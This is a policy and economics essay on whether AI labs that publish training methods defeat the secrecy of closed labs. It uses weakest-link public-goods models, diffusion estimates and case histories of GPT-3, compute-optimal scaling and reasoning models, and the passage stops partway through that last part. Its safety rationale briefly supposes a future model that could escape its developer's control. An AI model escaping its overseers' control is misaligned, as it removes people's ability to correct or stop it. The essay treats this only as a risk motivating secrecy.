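# Can one publishing AI lab undo the secrecy of all the others?

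## Training methods, model weights and the labs that publish them

Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, differ in how much they publish. Some sell access to a model and keep the rest private. Others let anyone download the model, and a few also explain how they built it. These choices matter for AI safety because some researchers want dangerous capabilities to spread slowly, and one company can't keep a training method secret once another has published it.

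### How developers train a model

A language model is a very long list of numbers and a comparatively short program that does arithmetic with them. The numbers are called weights, or parameters, and they start out random. During pretraining, the developer runs a huge amount of text through the model, which at each point assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. After enough repetitions, the model can plausibly continue almost any text, including computer code and exam answers.

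Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model writes whole answers, a scoring procedure grades them, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make highly graded answers more likely. In the first chatbots the grades came from human judgements, and *Opening up ChatGPT* (2023), a survey of open alternatives to OpenAI's chatbot, attributes much of the persuasiveness of such models to this step. Developers now also use grades that a computer can work out alone, for instance by checking a sum or running code. Reinforcement learning relies on abilities the model already has. Meta, the owner of Facebook, says its Muse Spark model acquires its basic understanding, reasoning and coding ability during pretraining.

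Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations. Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, published by Rethink Priorities in December 2022, examined GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in May 2020, and eight similar models. It set 10²³ operations as the threshold for a "GPT-3-like" model. Cottier estimated that the compute for GPT-3's final training run cost about $12 million (90% confidence interval: $5 million to $33 million) and that the compute for the whole project, including trial and error, cost about $49 million.

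How much a developer gets for that money depends on its methods. A method is knowledge of how to train a model: the architecture (the layout of the calculation), the learning algorithm, the settings, and the data recipe (which texts go in and in what proportions). In 2022, for example, researchers at DeepMind, Google's sister company, worked out how large a model should be for a given amount of computing. Cottier estimates that anyone who followed their rule could build a model as good as GPT-3 for roughly a third of the computing cost. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, so a lab that learns to reach the same performance with a third of the operations has in effect tripled its computers. To measure the efficiency of its rebuilt pretraining recipe, Meta trained a series of small models, fitted a curve to the results, and compared how many operations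 it took to reach a given level of performance.

### What a lab can release or withhold

Calling a lab "open" is imprecise, because a lab can publish some things and withhold others. *Opening up ChatGPT* assesses chatbots separately on data, models, documentation and access. A slightly different division is more useful for tracking how capabilities spread: the fact that something works, the method, the code and data, and the weights.

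Cottier ranked the factors that sped up the development of GPT-3-like models and put publicity about GPT-3's capabilities first, ahead of donated computing and free software for large-scale training. DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and machines. Cottier thinks they were held up because they had not grasped how useful such a model would be, or how predictably a larger one would improve. This is one researcher's judgement about one generation of models, but if it is even roughly right, a company that sells access to a new kind of model gives its rivals valuable information even if it keeps its training methods secret.

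Training methods are hard to guard. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for the research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), points out that this knowledge is scattered across source code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's memories, and that some of it can pass to an outsider in a few lines of code or a short conversation. The study identifies 44 ways an adversary might obtain it.

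Even with a full written description of a method, a researcher still has work to do to reproduce it, so code and data should be considered separately. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024) reports an attempt to reproduce published AI studies, which succeeded for 86% of those that had shared both code and data, but only 33% of those that had shared data alone. These percentages do not carry over to the largest models, because the studies were ordinary research papers and few outsiders could afford to repeat a frontier training run, whatever its developer shared. The gap does suggest how much can be lost when a researcher has to write a working program from a paper's description.

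Anyone who has a model's weights, and machines with enough memory to hold them, can run the model without training it. Cottier thought that by late 2022, hundreds to thousands of people had the means and skill to run a GPT-3-like model on their own. He was fairly confident (85%) that in the two years after GPT-3's publication, the only developers known to have built one were well-funded companies that did their own machine-learning research, sometimes in partnership with a university or a state body. Releasing weights therefore mostly increases the number of people who can use a model. A published method helps a smaller group, the labs with a lot of computing power, but they can use it to build the next model as well as the current one.

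A lab can publish a model's weights without publishing its training methods, as Meta's release of Muse Spark Open on 15 October 2026 illustrates. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives the model's size (816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time) and explains that two Apple desktop computers can run it, but contains no training recipe. The code that accompanies the weights is for running the model efficiently and tuning it further, according to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), rather than for training it from scratch.

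Open weights reveal one part of the method, since nobody can run a model without knowing its architecture. Arab 48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026), a news report on the release, describes the main design choice. Certain layers of the model contain 256 "experts", or separate blocks of weights, and the model uses 8 of them for any given token. When Meta launched the original Muse Spark in April 2026 without releasing its weights, *Life After Llama*, an article on the launch, listed the parameter count, the architecture, the training data and the training methods among the things undisclosed. Together, the October announcement and the weights reveal the parameter count and the architecture. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), the form it completed for the European market, gives data quantities only as ranges. A rival could run the model and still not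 know what data Meta trained it on or how Meta set up the reinforcement learning.

### Closed, open-weight and publishing labs

A closed lab releases neither the weights nor the training methods of its best models. Anthropic, for example, lets customers send requests to Claude over the internet but keeps the model on servers it controls or rents. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, puts OpenAI's GPT models in the same group. OpenAI fits the definition even though it released a downloadable model, gpt-oss, in August 2025, because it did not release its stronger ones.

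An open-weight lab lets others download its models' weights, whether or not it explains how it trained them. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, is a current example. A publishing lab describes its training methods in enough detail for others to use them. Ai2, an American non-profit institute, publishes about as much as a lab can. Lambert, who helped build its OLMo models, lists them as fully open, with public weights, data and code.

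Most publishing labs release only part of their work. Nvidia, the chip maker, releases much of the data behind its Nemotron models but holds some back. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative, the body that maintains the standard definition of open source, asks for. It also mentions a Swiss public consortium, apparently not among the sixteen, that released weights, data and training code together. A lab can still count as a publishing lab without releasing all three. Its technical report may leave out the data entirely but describe a learning algorithm well enough for a rival to copy it.

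The publishing labs that matter most to secrecy are the near-frontier developers, those whose best model is within about a year of the most capable models anywhere. DeepSeek and Alibaba, both Chinese, are the usual examples. The best open-weight models are well within that limit. Mozilla calculates that open-weight models reach a given score about 4.4 months after closed models do, and cites a figure of about four months from the research institute Epoch AI.

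A company can also switch between publishing and withholding its weights, as Meta did twice in 2026. After years of offering the weights of its Llama models for download, it launched Muse Spark in April, which The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* described as the company's first AI model without open weights. By August, Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported that Meta had released a smaller open model, Muse Glimmer, and had promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, a promise it kept in October. Meta still withheld the weights of its strongest models, the Muse Wonder series, which customers can reach only through Meta's own services, according to Arab 48. Because one company can publish the weights of some models and withhold those of others, the label "open-weight" describes a particular release more reliably than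 it describes a company.

### How methods and models spread

Diffusion is the spread of a method or capability from the developer that first had it to others. Cottier also applies the word to trained models, datasets and code, and studied four routes. In open publication, the original authors release their work publicly or permit someone else to. In replication, another lab trains a model from scratch with an identical architecture and comes within 2% of the original's performance on the same tests. In incremental research, researchers make a small change to an existing method and produce something comparable or better. In multiple discovery, two groups arrive at the same idea independently. The form of multiple discovery that matters most for secrecy is rediscovery, in which one lab finds a method and keeps it secret, and another later finds it independently.

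GPT-3 spread by several of these routes. OpenAI published a paper on the model but withheld the weights. Over the next two years, other labs built their own versions through incremental research. Cottier counted nine, and none of their developers made the weights widely available. In May 2022, Meta released OPT-175B, a deliberate replication of GPT-3, and let researchers apply to download it. He estimates that from then on, more people had a GPT-3-like model through open publication than had developed one.

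He thought multiple discovery had played no significant part. He guessed that if OpenAI had not published, another developer would have needed six months to find either a model with GPT-3's capabilities or the scaling laws behind it, which relate a model's performance to its size and training. His 90% interval ran from one month to eighteen, so OpenAI's silence might have delayed others by too little to be worth the trouble, or by as much as a year and a half.

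Progress by one route also helps the others. Datasets, smaller models, software tools and published details, such as how to split one training run across many chips, all make the next large model easier to build, even when its original developer has released neither weights nor code. Cottier calls this a diffusion cascade. A lab that hides one algorithm but publishes everything related to it may therefore have hidden little.

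He set aside theft and leaks because they did not seem to have mattered up to then. Developers can also catch up without anyone publishing through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Distillation copies capability without revealing the training method, so a lab can keep its method secret and still lose ground. Ars Technica reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied the US government for help against large-scale distillation.

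### Why keep a method secret

The safety argument for withholding training methods is that publishing them lets more developers build the most capable systems and shortens the leader's lead. If a future model could help a small group make a biological weapon, or could escape its developer's control, then the fewer organisations that know how to train it, the smaller the chance that one of them is reckless or malicious. A longer lead also helps, because a developer is more likely to stop and fix a dangerous model if its rivals are a year behind than if they are a month behind. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make the first point cautiously, writing that disclosure could "in some cases" lower the barriers to dangerous capabilities. They also note that methods confer a commercial advantage. A method that cuts training costs by two thirds is worth most to a company when no rival has it, so labs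 have a commercial reason for secrecy as well as a safety one, and a lab's silence is weak evidence that it is worried about catastrophe.

Labs have delayed publication partly because of risk. Cottier estimates that OpenAI could have had its GPT-3 paper ready four months earlier than it did, and DeepMind its paper on Gopher, a similar model, nine months earlier. It seemed to him that both labs delayed partly to postpone wide access to a powerful model.

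But secrecy also has drawbacks. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024) credits public access to research papers with helping to advance the field, including many improvements to the transformer, the architecture underlying today's language models. Lambert argues that safety requires more openness. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judge that protection against the most capable states could require isolated buildings, and intensive vetting and travel restrictions for staff, all of which would slow the research that a lab is trying to protect.

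Whether secrecy is worth those drawbacks depends partly on people outside the lab. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's account of releasing GPT-2 in stages, notes that the effect of one lab's decision to publish often depends on what other labs decide. Do several closed labs achieve anything by keeping a method secret if one near-frontier developer finds it and publishes it?

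## The weakest-link argument and its arithmetic

One answer is that they achieve nothing, because a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. At least one capable publishing lab already has the methods that closed labs hide, or will soon get them.
2. Its reports are detailed enough for other labs to use.
3. Missing methods are what holds followers back.
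4. Nobody can stop that lab from publishing.

The conclusion is that secrecy at the other labs delays nothing.

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, holds a version of this view. Sun (2025), in *What does the man behind DeepSeek want*, quotes him as saying that any competitive advantage created by closed-source AI will be short-lived, and that OpenAI's secrecy won't stop others from catching up. Liang was talking about business, and his company benefits if he is right. But the point also applies to safety, since a lab that can't stop rivals from matching its product can't stop them from matching its dangerous abilities.

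Mozilla estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by only about four months. Fortune's *Has the AI race shifted from U.S. vs. China* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's V4 Flash came within one point of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. These results are decent evidence for the premise that publishing labs soon reach similar capabilities, but weaker evidence for the premise that they find the same methods, because a lab can also reach a score through distillation or by spending more on computing.

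Outsiders try to use what publishing labs describe. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems step by step. *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (Gibney, 2025) reported that by September researchers were trying to apply R1's training methods to existing models and to subjects beyond mathematics and coding. But Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* describes many studies that aimed partly to understand those methods better, which suggests that DeepSeek had left some things unexplained.

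Liang himself gives a reason to doubt that missing methods are the main thing holding followers back. OODA Loop's *DeepSeek’s Liang Wenfeng breaks his silence* reports that in a leaked talk to investors, he called access to computing power the main gap between the US and China. If he is right, followers without enough chips would be stuck with or without the methods. Secrecy would then delay them very little even if every lab kept it, and a publishing lab would have very little to undo. So someone who rejects the premise about missing methods can still think secrecy is futile, but can't blame the publisher for it.

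ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* reports that DeepSeek has committed to open-sourcing all its models, and Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation* quotes Liang comparing open source to a cultural practice rather than a business one. A lab with that attitude may be hard to buy off, but it could still decide to stop publishing, as Meta did for a while with its model weights in April 2026.

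Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because of the word "soon". If a publishing lab will get a method in eight months, closed labs that keep quiet until then may delay its spread by eight months. The premises support only the weaker conclusion that secrecy can't delay a method's spread for longer than the publisher needs to get it. Whether that delay is much better than none depends on the numbers.

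### Weakest-link and best-shot goods

The comparison with a chain has an exact version in economics. A public good is a benefit that is available to everyone and that one person can enjoy without leaving less for others. Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what each person contributes. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that there are other possibilities. Under the weakest-link rule, the amount everyone gets equals the smallest contribution:

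X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

This happens when each person is responsible for one link of a chain, so that each has a veto over the total. Under the best-shot rule, the amount equals the largest contribution:

X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

That fits cases with one overwhelmingly important prize that anybody's attempt might win. The economist Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates both with the defence of a city. If a wall varies in height and attackers can choose where to attack, safety depends on its lowest point. If the city has several walls and only the highest one matters, one good wall is enough.

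For people who want dangerous methods to spread slowly, the public good is delay. Every lab that has a method must keep it secret, because the first to publish ends the delay for everyone. This makes secrecy a weakest-link good. Publication is a best-shot good for people who want methods to spread, since the public good they need is a usable description, which one lab can supply alone.

Taking the maximum understates how much publishing labs reveal together, because they don't all publish the same things. If one lab describes a new architecture and another describes a new learning algorithm, readers learn about both. The weakest link can differ from method to method, so a lab that keeps nine out of ten methods secret can still be the weakest link for the one it publishes.

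Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues apply the two rules to safety in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. Unsafe development in one place can endanger everyone, as a disease outbreak can, so safe development depends on the weakest link. A breakthrough in formally verifying how a system behaves, for example, would be a best-shot good because everyone could adopt it. The researchers also note that safety research often improves capabilities. When a method does both, a lab that publishes it provides a best-shot good, the safety advance, but also breaks a weakest-link one, the secrecy around capabilities.

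The two rules also give labs different incentives. In Varian's model, each party chooses its effort by weighing what it gains if the system works against the cost of that effort. Under the weakest-link rule, a party gains nothing by doing more than the least willing party, so everyone matches the effort of whoever has the lowest ratio of benefit to cost. Adding parties therefore tends to make the system less reliable, because a larger group is more likely to include a very reluctant member. In the case of secrecy, that member would be a lab that sees little danger in fast diffusion, or that gains many users and recruits by publishing.

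If closed labs wanted only delay, Varian's result would imply that they should give up secrecy once a capable rival publishes. Their commercial reasons for secrecy help explain why they have not.

Hirshleifer was fairly optimistic about weakest-link goods, because people are less tempted to leave the work to others when their own failure would ruin the result for everyone, including themselves. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this in the laboratory and found, as they had expected, that free riding was least common under the weakest-link rule and most common under the best-shot rule. This offers little reassurance about secrecy among AI labs, because everyone in a public-goods experiment gains when more of the good is provided. An AI lab that thinks publication is good for the world doesn't want more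 secrecy, so it isn't free riding when it publishes.

Secrecy may not be a pure weakest-link good. *Introductions of Invasive Species* (Burnett 2006) treats keeping out invasive species as a "weaker link" good, meaning that effort above the lowest contribution still helps, but progressively less. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer 1985), a correction to the earlier article, gives a formula that covers such cases. It ranks the contributions from smallest to largest, multiplies each by a weight, and adds them up. A weight of one on the smallest contribution and zero on the others gives the weakest-link rule, while a weight of one on every contribution gives the ordinary sum. Secrecy about training methods is probably close to the weakest-link case but not identical to it, because after one lab has published a method, another lab's silence can still deprive readers of better settings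 or of confirmation that the method works on a larger model.

### The public date of one method

The public date of a method is the day on which a usable description of it is first open to all. Let *tᵢ* be the month in which lab *i* gets the method, and *dᵢ* the number of months it then waits before publishing. For a lab that never publishes, *dᵢ* is infinite. The public date *T* is the earliest month in which any lab publishes:

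T = min(t₁ + d₁, t₂ + d₂, …, tₙ + dₙ)

If every lab published immediately, a discovery would become public in the month it was first made. The delay due to secrecy is the time between that month and the month it actually becomes public.

Suppose there are four labs. A and B are closed and find a method in months 0 and 6, respectively. C finds it in month 12 and publishes it immediately, and D does the same in month 18. The table assumes that any lab that doesn't keep the method secret publishes it as soon as it has it.

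| Labs that stay silent | Public date | Delay due to secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Month 0 | None |
| B only | Month 0 | None |
| A only | Month 6 | 6 months |
| A and B | Month 12 | 12 months |
| A, B and C | Month 18 | 18 months |
| All four | When a fifth lab publishes | Unknown |

Together, A's and B's silence creates a 12-month delay, and C's silence would add six more months. C's publishing therefore caps the delay well above zero. How much any one lab's silence adds depends on what the others do. B's silence adds six months if A is also silent and nothing if A publishes.

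These round numbers are illustrative. If C found and published the method in month 4, which is closer to the lag Mozilla calculates, A's silence would keep the method secret for only four months. B's silence would have no effect, since B would find the method after it was public.

There is some reason to expect C to come later than A. In a discussion on ChinaTalk, Li Hang agreed with a view he attributed to Harry Shum, a former Microsoft executive, that whether a company open-sources depends on its position. In this view, the best company won't, the second-best won't if it wants to compete with the best, and the third or fourth might, to gain some advantage. If that is generally true, the labs that publish will tend to be those that get methods later, and the leader will usually gain at least a little time by staying silent.

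The public date also depends on how complete C's report is. If C leaves out a step that nobody else can work out, the report isn't a usable description, and the date moves to month 18, when D publishes. A can also shorten the delay without publishing anything. Suppose A starts selling a model trained with the method in month 2. Staff at C notice what the model can do, guess that such a method exists, and find it in month 8 instead of month 12. A has then lost four months of delay by revealing that there was a method to find.

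### How much one more silent lab adds

Suppose each of *n* labs has the same constant chance per month of finding and publishing a method, with an average wait of 24 months. The chance that a particular lab has not published after *t* months is *e*^(−*t*/24). If the labs are independent, the chance that none of them has published is that number raised to the power *n*, or *e*^(−*nt*/24). The average wait for the first publication is therefore 24/*n* months.

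| Potential publishers | Average wait for the first | Added by silencing one of them |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 months | 0.4 months |
| 4 | 6 months | 2 months |
| 3 | 8 months | 4 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1 | 24 months | No publisher remains |

Silencing one of four publishers adds two months, and silencing one of two adds 12. In general, going from *n* publishers to *n* − 1 adds 24/(*n*(*n* − 1)) months, so the more labs still publish, the less it matters if one stops. A campaign that persuades three of the four to stop adds 18 months altogether, 12 of them from the third lab. If it gives up after the first, it adds only two.

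The weakest assumption in this calculation is that the labs are independent. When a leader launches an impressive model, as OpenAI did with GPT-3, all its rivals learn that something is possible and start looking for it at the same time. Suppose a launch doubles every lab's chance of finding and publishing the method in a given month, so that each lab's average wait falls to 12 months. Four publishers then take three months on average to produce the first report, and silencing one of them adds one month rather than two. If the launch leads them all to take the same approach and finish in the same month, silencing three of the four adds no delay.

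Dependence can also have the opposite effect. If D's researchers have been relying on C's earlier reports, silencing C slows D down too, so it has a larger effect than the table suggests.

The assumption of a constant monthly chance is also doubtful. Yin and Wang's *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) analysed 6.8 million attempts at about 6,700 tasks, in fields from superconducting materials and AI benchmarks to Formula 1 racing. The waits between records were heavy-tailed, meaning that records came in quick bursts with some extremely long gaps between them. The longer a field had gone without a record, the longer the next one was likely to take. If the chance were constant, the time since the last record would not affect the remaining wait.

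Yin and Wang counted waits in attempts rather than months, and breaking a record is not the same as rediscovering a secret method, so their result is only a hint about how labs behave. To see what heavy tails would do to the table, suppose the average wait is still 24 months but the chance of waiting longer than *w* months is (1 + *w*/12)^(−1.5), which has a tail in the range they found. Two publishers then need six months on average to produce the first report, instead of 12, and four need 2.4 months instead of six. An extra publisher helps readers more under these conditions because it protects them against one lab's very long wait. The last remaining publisher also matters even more than before. Silencing one of four publishers now adds only one month to the average wait, while silencing one of two adds 18.

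### Many methods at once

Each method becomes public on its own date, but labs find new methods all the time, so a leader always has some that have spread and some that haven't. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, studies how long one country could pause AI development before a rival caught up. Gan treats the spread of methods as a continuous flow. In the model, the follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which closes a fixed fraction, δ (delta), of its gap with the leader each month.

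The simplest version holds both sides' speeds constant. Call the leader's speed *v*, the speed of the follower's own research *u*, and the gap between them *G*. In a month the leader adds *v* to the gap. The follower takes away *u* through research and δ*G* through diffusion. The gap therefore changes by

v − u − δG

per month. When the gap is small, there is little to copy, and the leader pulls away. When it is large, there is a lot to copy, and the follower gains. In between is a gap at which the two effects balance, where the change is zero:

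G = (v − u)/δ

Capability here is measured in months of the leader's progress, so the leader's speed, *v*, is 1. If the follower advances 0.4 a month through its own research and closes 10% of the gap each month through diffusion, the gap settles at (1 − 0.4)/0.1, or six months. At that distance, the follower gains 0.4 a month from research and 0.6 from diffusion, which matches the leader's pace.

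Without diffusion, the gap would grow by 0.6 months every month, or just over seven months a year, for as long as both labs kept going. The model supports a modest version of the weakest-link argument, in which diffusion from a publishing lab stops the leader's advantage from growing indefinitely but doesn't eliminate it.

To see how much the leader's own secrecy matters, suppose that 0.04 of the 0.1 comes from the leader's papers and 0.06 from other routes, mostly the reports of publishing labs. If the leader stops publishing, δ falls to 0.06 and the steady gap grows from six months to ten. It stops at ten because other labs still publish. The gap approaches its new level at the rate δ, so after a year the leader has gained only about two of the four extra months.

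Gan's own scenario is more complicated because computing power and research productivity grow over time. The follower starts six months behind, closes 10.6% of the gap each month, and gets 81% of its initial progress from diffusion. These figures are based on a forecast, not measurements. The six-month lag comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which also estimated that the follower would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. Gan set the diffusion rate to make the model fit both numbers.

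Catching up takes 12 months, twice the lag, because the follower has less to copy as it gets closer to a leader that has stopped, and it must cover the last stretch by its own slow research. A follower that had kept pace entirely by its own research would catch up in six months. When Gan halves the rate of diffusion, the catch-up time rises only from 12 months to 14.9, because slower diffusion has little effect on the last stretch, where the follower relies on its own research.

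Gan simplifies by applying the same rate of diffusion to the whole gap, including the leader's newest methods. But a publishing lab can only describe what it has found. If only the leader has thought of a method, other labs' reports won't help a follower with it until somebody rediscovers it. Closed labs can probably keep their newest methods secret for longer than a single rate implies, and their older ones for less time.

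### What closed labs take from open ones

In Gan's model, methods flow only from the leader to the follower, and only until the two are level. In reality, a leader can also learn from labs behind it. Anthropic's researchers can read a DeepSeek report on the day it appears, and DeepSeek's researchers get no comparable report in return. Varian's account of best-shot goods predicts this pattern, in which one party contributes and the rest free ride.

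Suppose a closed lab and a publishing lab are equally good at research. Each finds six useful methods in a year, two of which the other also finds. At the end of the year the closed lab has ten methods, its own six plus the four new ones it read about. The publishing lab has only its own six, because the closed lab published nothing.

The leader can't keep those four methods secret forever, because other labs will rediscover them or its own staff will accidentally reveal them. But it can keep replacing them with new ones. If it finds four private methods a year and each becomes public after 12 months, it will have about four at any given time. If each becomes public after six months, it will have about two. A lab that publishes faster therefore reduces the number of private methods the leader has at a time, but the leader will still have some as long as it keeps finding new ones.

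This is partly good for safety because it lengthens the leader's lead, but open reports also make the leader faster. If they raise its speed from 1 to 1.1 in the example above, and the follower's own research is no quicker than before, the steady gap grows from six months to seven and the world's most capable model improves 10% faster. That might be acceptable to someone who worries mainly about how many labs have a dangerous capability, but not to someone who worries about how soon the first lab gets it.

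Yin and Wang have some evidence on how much a secret helps its holder. In their model, an innovator can either start afresh or improve the best existing solution one component at a time. Small improvements are much easier, but only for people who can see the best solution. They tested this on data-science contests in which competitors did not see one another's solutions. The current record holders kept breaking records at a nearly constant rate, while everyone else's rate fell steeply as attempts accumulated. Yin and Wang suggest that closed AI labs may have a similar advantage. That seems plausible, though skill may explain part of the difference in the contests, since record holders are presumably better than average at setting records.

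They also looked at a series of programming contests that at first showed everyone's solutions immediately and later hid them for the first two days. Over the same length of time, competitors set about 2.3 times as many records when they could see each other's work as when they couldn't. The organisers hid every solution, and no competitor could decide to publish, so the contests are closer to the row of the table in which all four labs are silent than to the one in which only A and B are. This makes the ratio a poor estimate of how much closed labs slow the field down when another lab still publishes. With C publishing, outsiders can make small improvements to C's latest methods, and they lack only whatever A and B have found since.

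## How three secret methods became public

The weakest-link argument's first premise is that a publishing lab has, or will soon have, whatever closed labs hide. Three recent language-model methods, each private for a while before someone published it, are good tests of this premise. The first is making an ordinary language model very large, which produced GPT-3. The second is compute-optimal scaling, a rule for dividing a computing budget between the size of a model and the amount of text it trains on. The third is a particular use of reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

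| Method | In private hands by | First visible sign | Usable public description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large language models | About October 2019 | May 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 paper | May 2020, from OpenAI |
| Compute-optimal scaling | Probably 2021 | Autumn 2021, a remark by OpenAI's chief executive | March 2022, from DeepMind |
| Reasoning models | November 2023 at the latest | September 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview | January 2025, from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI |

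The dates in the second column are rough because labs rarely announce when they discovered something, but the last column is more certain. In two of the three cases, a leading developer published the method. Reasoning models are the only case where labs outside the leading group published what a leader was hiding, which is the situation the premise describes.

### GPT-3 and the models that followed

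In his case studies for Rethink Priorities, Cottier's best guess is that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 about seven months before presenting it. He allows three months for testing and writing, and attributes the other four to deliberate delay. An OpenAI employee told the researcher Toby Shevlane that the company had held the paper back, and that the wait was stressful because it would have hurt the company if another lab had published first.

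OpenAI then published most of the method. It kept the weights and training code private but described the architecture and settings. A few months earlier, it had published the scaling laws that made such a large model look worthwhile. In all his case studies, Cottier found that developers openly described the training process, architecture and settings but were much less likely to release code, data or weights.

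He also tried to estimate how much each item would help a follower. Knowing all the settings saves about 8% of the computing cost of a replication (90% interval: 1% to 20%). EleutherAI, a volunteer research collective that set out to replicate GPT-3, saved about a month by copying OpenAI's settings for its smaller GPT-NeoX-20B model. The lack of public training code delayed EleutherAI by around two months, and the lack of a ready-made dataset added another four weeks. Meta, with more engineers, lost only about two weeks because of the missing code. These are guesses with wide intervals, but if they are roughly right, the details OpenAI withheld delayed its followers by weeks or a few months.

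DeepMind finished training Gopher, a better model than GPT-3, in December 2020, seven months after OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper. Outsiders learned of Gopher only a year later, mostly because DeepMind deliberately delayed announcing it. Meta's replication of GPT-3, OPT-175B, appeared 23 months after OpenAI's paper.

Meta's project to replicate GPT-3 seems to have taken only about 11 of the weeks in those 23 months, including 33 days for the final training run. Meta had a core team of 11 people, against 25 for GPT-3, and Cottier estimates that the final run cost $1.7 million in computing, about a seventh of what OpenAI's cost. Newer chips account for much of the saving. OPT-175B scored about 2% below GPT-3 on average across 14 tests. Meta probably wasn't working on a replication for most of the two years. The gap between the two models therefore reflects both the difficulty of the work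 and the time it took a company with enough computers to decide to do it.

What if OpenAI had said nothing? Cottier's answer, a delay of about six months, is a judgement rather than a measurement. A related calculation shows how uncertain it is. He tried to work out how much earlier GPT-3 arrived than experts would have expected, and used three approaches:

- The average growth in training compute pointed to a GPT-3-sized run 25 months after the real one.
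- Record-setting language models often use about ten times as much compute as the average, and allowing for that cut the figure to two months.
- A researcher who had trained large models thought GPT-3 had pushed other labs in this direction about a year early.

He weighted the three estimates of 25, 2 and 12 months at 30%, 50% and 20%, which gives an average of 11 months. With estimates so far apart, the average isn't very informative, but none of them is zero. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher at DeepMind, told him that colleagues there had begun scaling up language models before GPT-3 appeared, and that GPT-3 added an organisational push. That makes the shorter estimates a little more believable.

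So in May 2020 the premise was probably false. No publishing lab had a GPT-3 of its own, and OpenAI chose to publish even though it could have kept its lead for perhaps another half a year by staying silent.

### When secrecy provokes publication

EleutherAI, Meta and BigScience all built open models partly because OpenAI refused to release GPT-3's weights. BigScience, a large research collaboration, trained its model, BLOOM, on a French public supercomputer. Meta's researchers complained that restricted access had kept others from studying how large language models work, and BigScience wanted more than a few companies to be able to study them. Cottier describes these efforts as a reactive push for openness.

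The calculation of the public date assumed that each lab's waiting time was independent of the others'. But if one lab's silence annoys another into publishing, the second lab's waiting time depends on the first's, and secrecy partly defeats its own purpose. A closed lab that wants to delay the public date therefore has a reason to give outside researchers some supervised access, because that access removes one motive for building an open rival.

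In this case the reaction came too late to help the leading developers much. The open models arrived around two years after GPT-3, and by then DeepMind and Google had trained better ones. Cottier was 90% confident that training code released so late would speed up the leading developers by no more than a month, because they already had their own code. The reaction mostly benefited academics and independent researchers, who finally got weights to study.

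Cottier also made forecasts in 2022, which have held up fairly well. He was 70% confident that the top three developers, which he took to be Google, DeepMind and OpenAI, would become more closed on average. In March 2023 OpenAI launched GPT-4, which it had finished training the previous August. A day after the launch, Robert_AIZI (2023) observed in *GPT-4: What we (I) know about it* that outsiders knew almost nothing about the model's architecture. Cottier was 65% confident that Google would release fewer of its best models. Google has since kept the weights of its Gemini models private, while offering smaller models, called Gemma, for download.

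His most relevant forecast for the weakest-link argument was that, for the next five years, at least one developer would stay within a year of the best models and want to spread its capabilities. He gave this a 70% chance and named Meta as a candidate. The forecast has held so far, partly because of DeepSeek, which was founded in 2023, after he wrote. A reader who relied on the first premise in 2022 would have been right, but would have been taking a real risk.

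### Compute-optimal scaling

The compute needed to train a standard language model is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens. A lab with a fixed compute budget can therefore train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more. In 2020, OpenAI researchers published a rule for this tradeoff, under which a lab with ten times the budget should make its model 5.5 times larger and its dataset only 1.8 times larger.

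Most developers made their models larger without training them on more text. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, Gopher 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG, a model from Microsoft and Nvidia, 530 billion, yet each was trained on about 300 billion tokens or slightly fewer. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) showed that this wasted compute. They trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, to find a better balance between model size and training data.

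The researchers estimated the best model size for a given computing budget in three ways. The easiest to picture used nine fixed budgets. At each budget, they trained models of many sizes and gave the smaller ones more text, so that every model used the same amount of computing. Then they plotted each model's final loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, against its size. The points formed a U-shaped curve, with the best size for that budget at the bottom. Smaller models had higher losses because they couldn't make use of all their text, and larger ones because they were trained on too little text for their size.

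A line fitted through the lowest points of the nine curves showed that the best model size grew with compute to the power 0.49, and the best amount of training text with compute to the power 0.51. Ten times the compute should therefore make both about three times larger. In practice, this comes to about 20 tokens of text per parameter.

Another of their estimates fitted a formula to all the runs:

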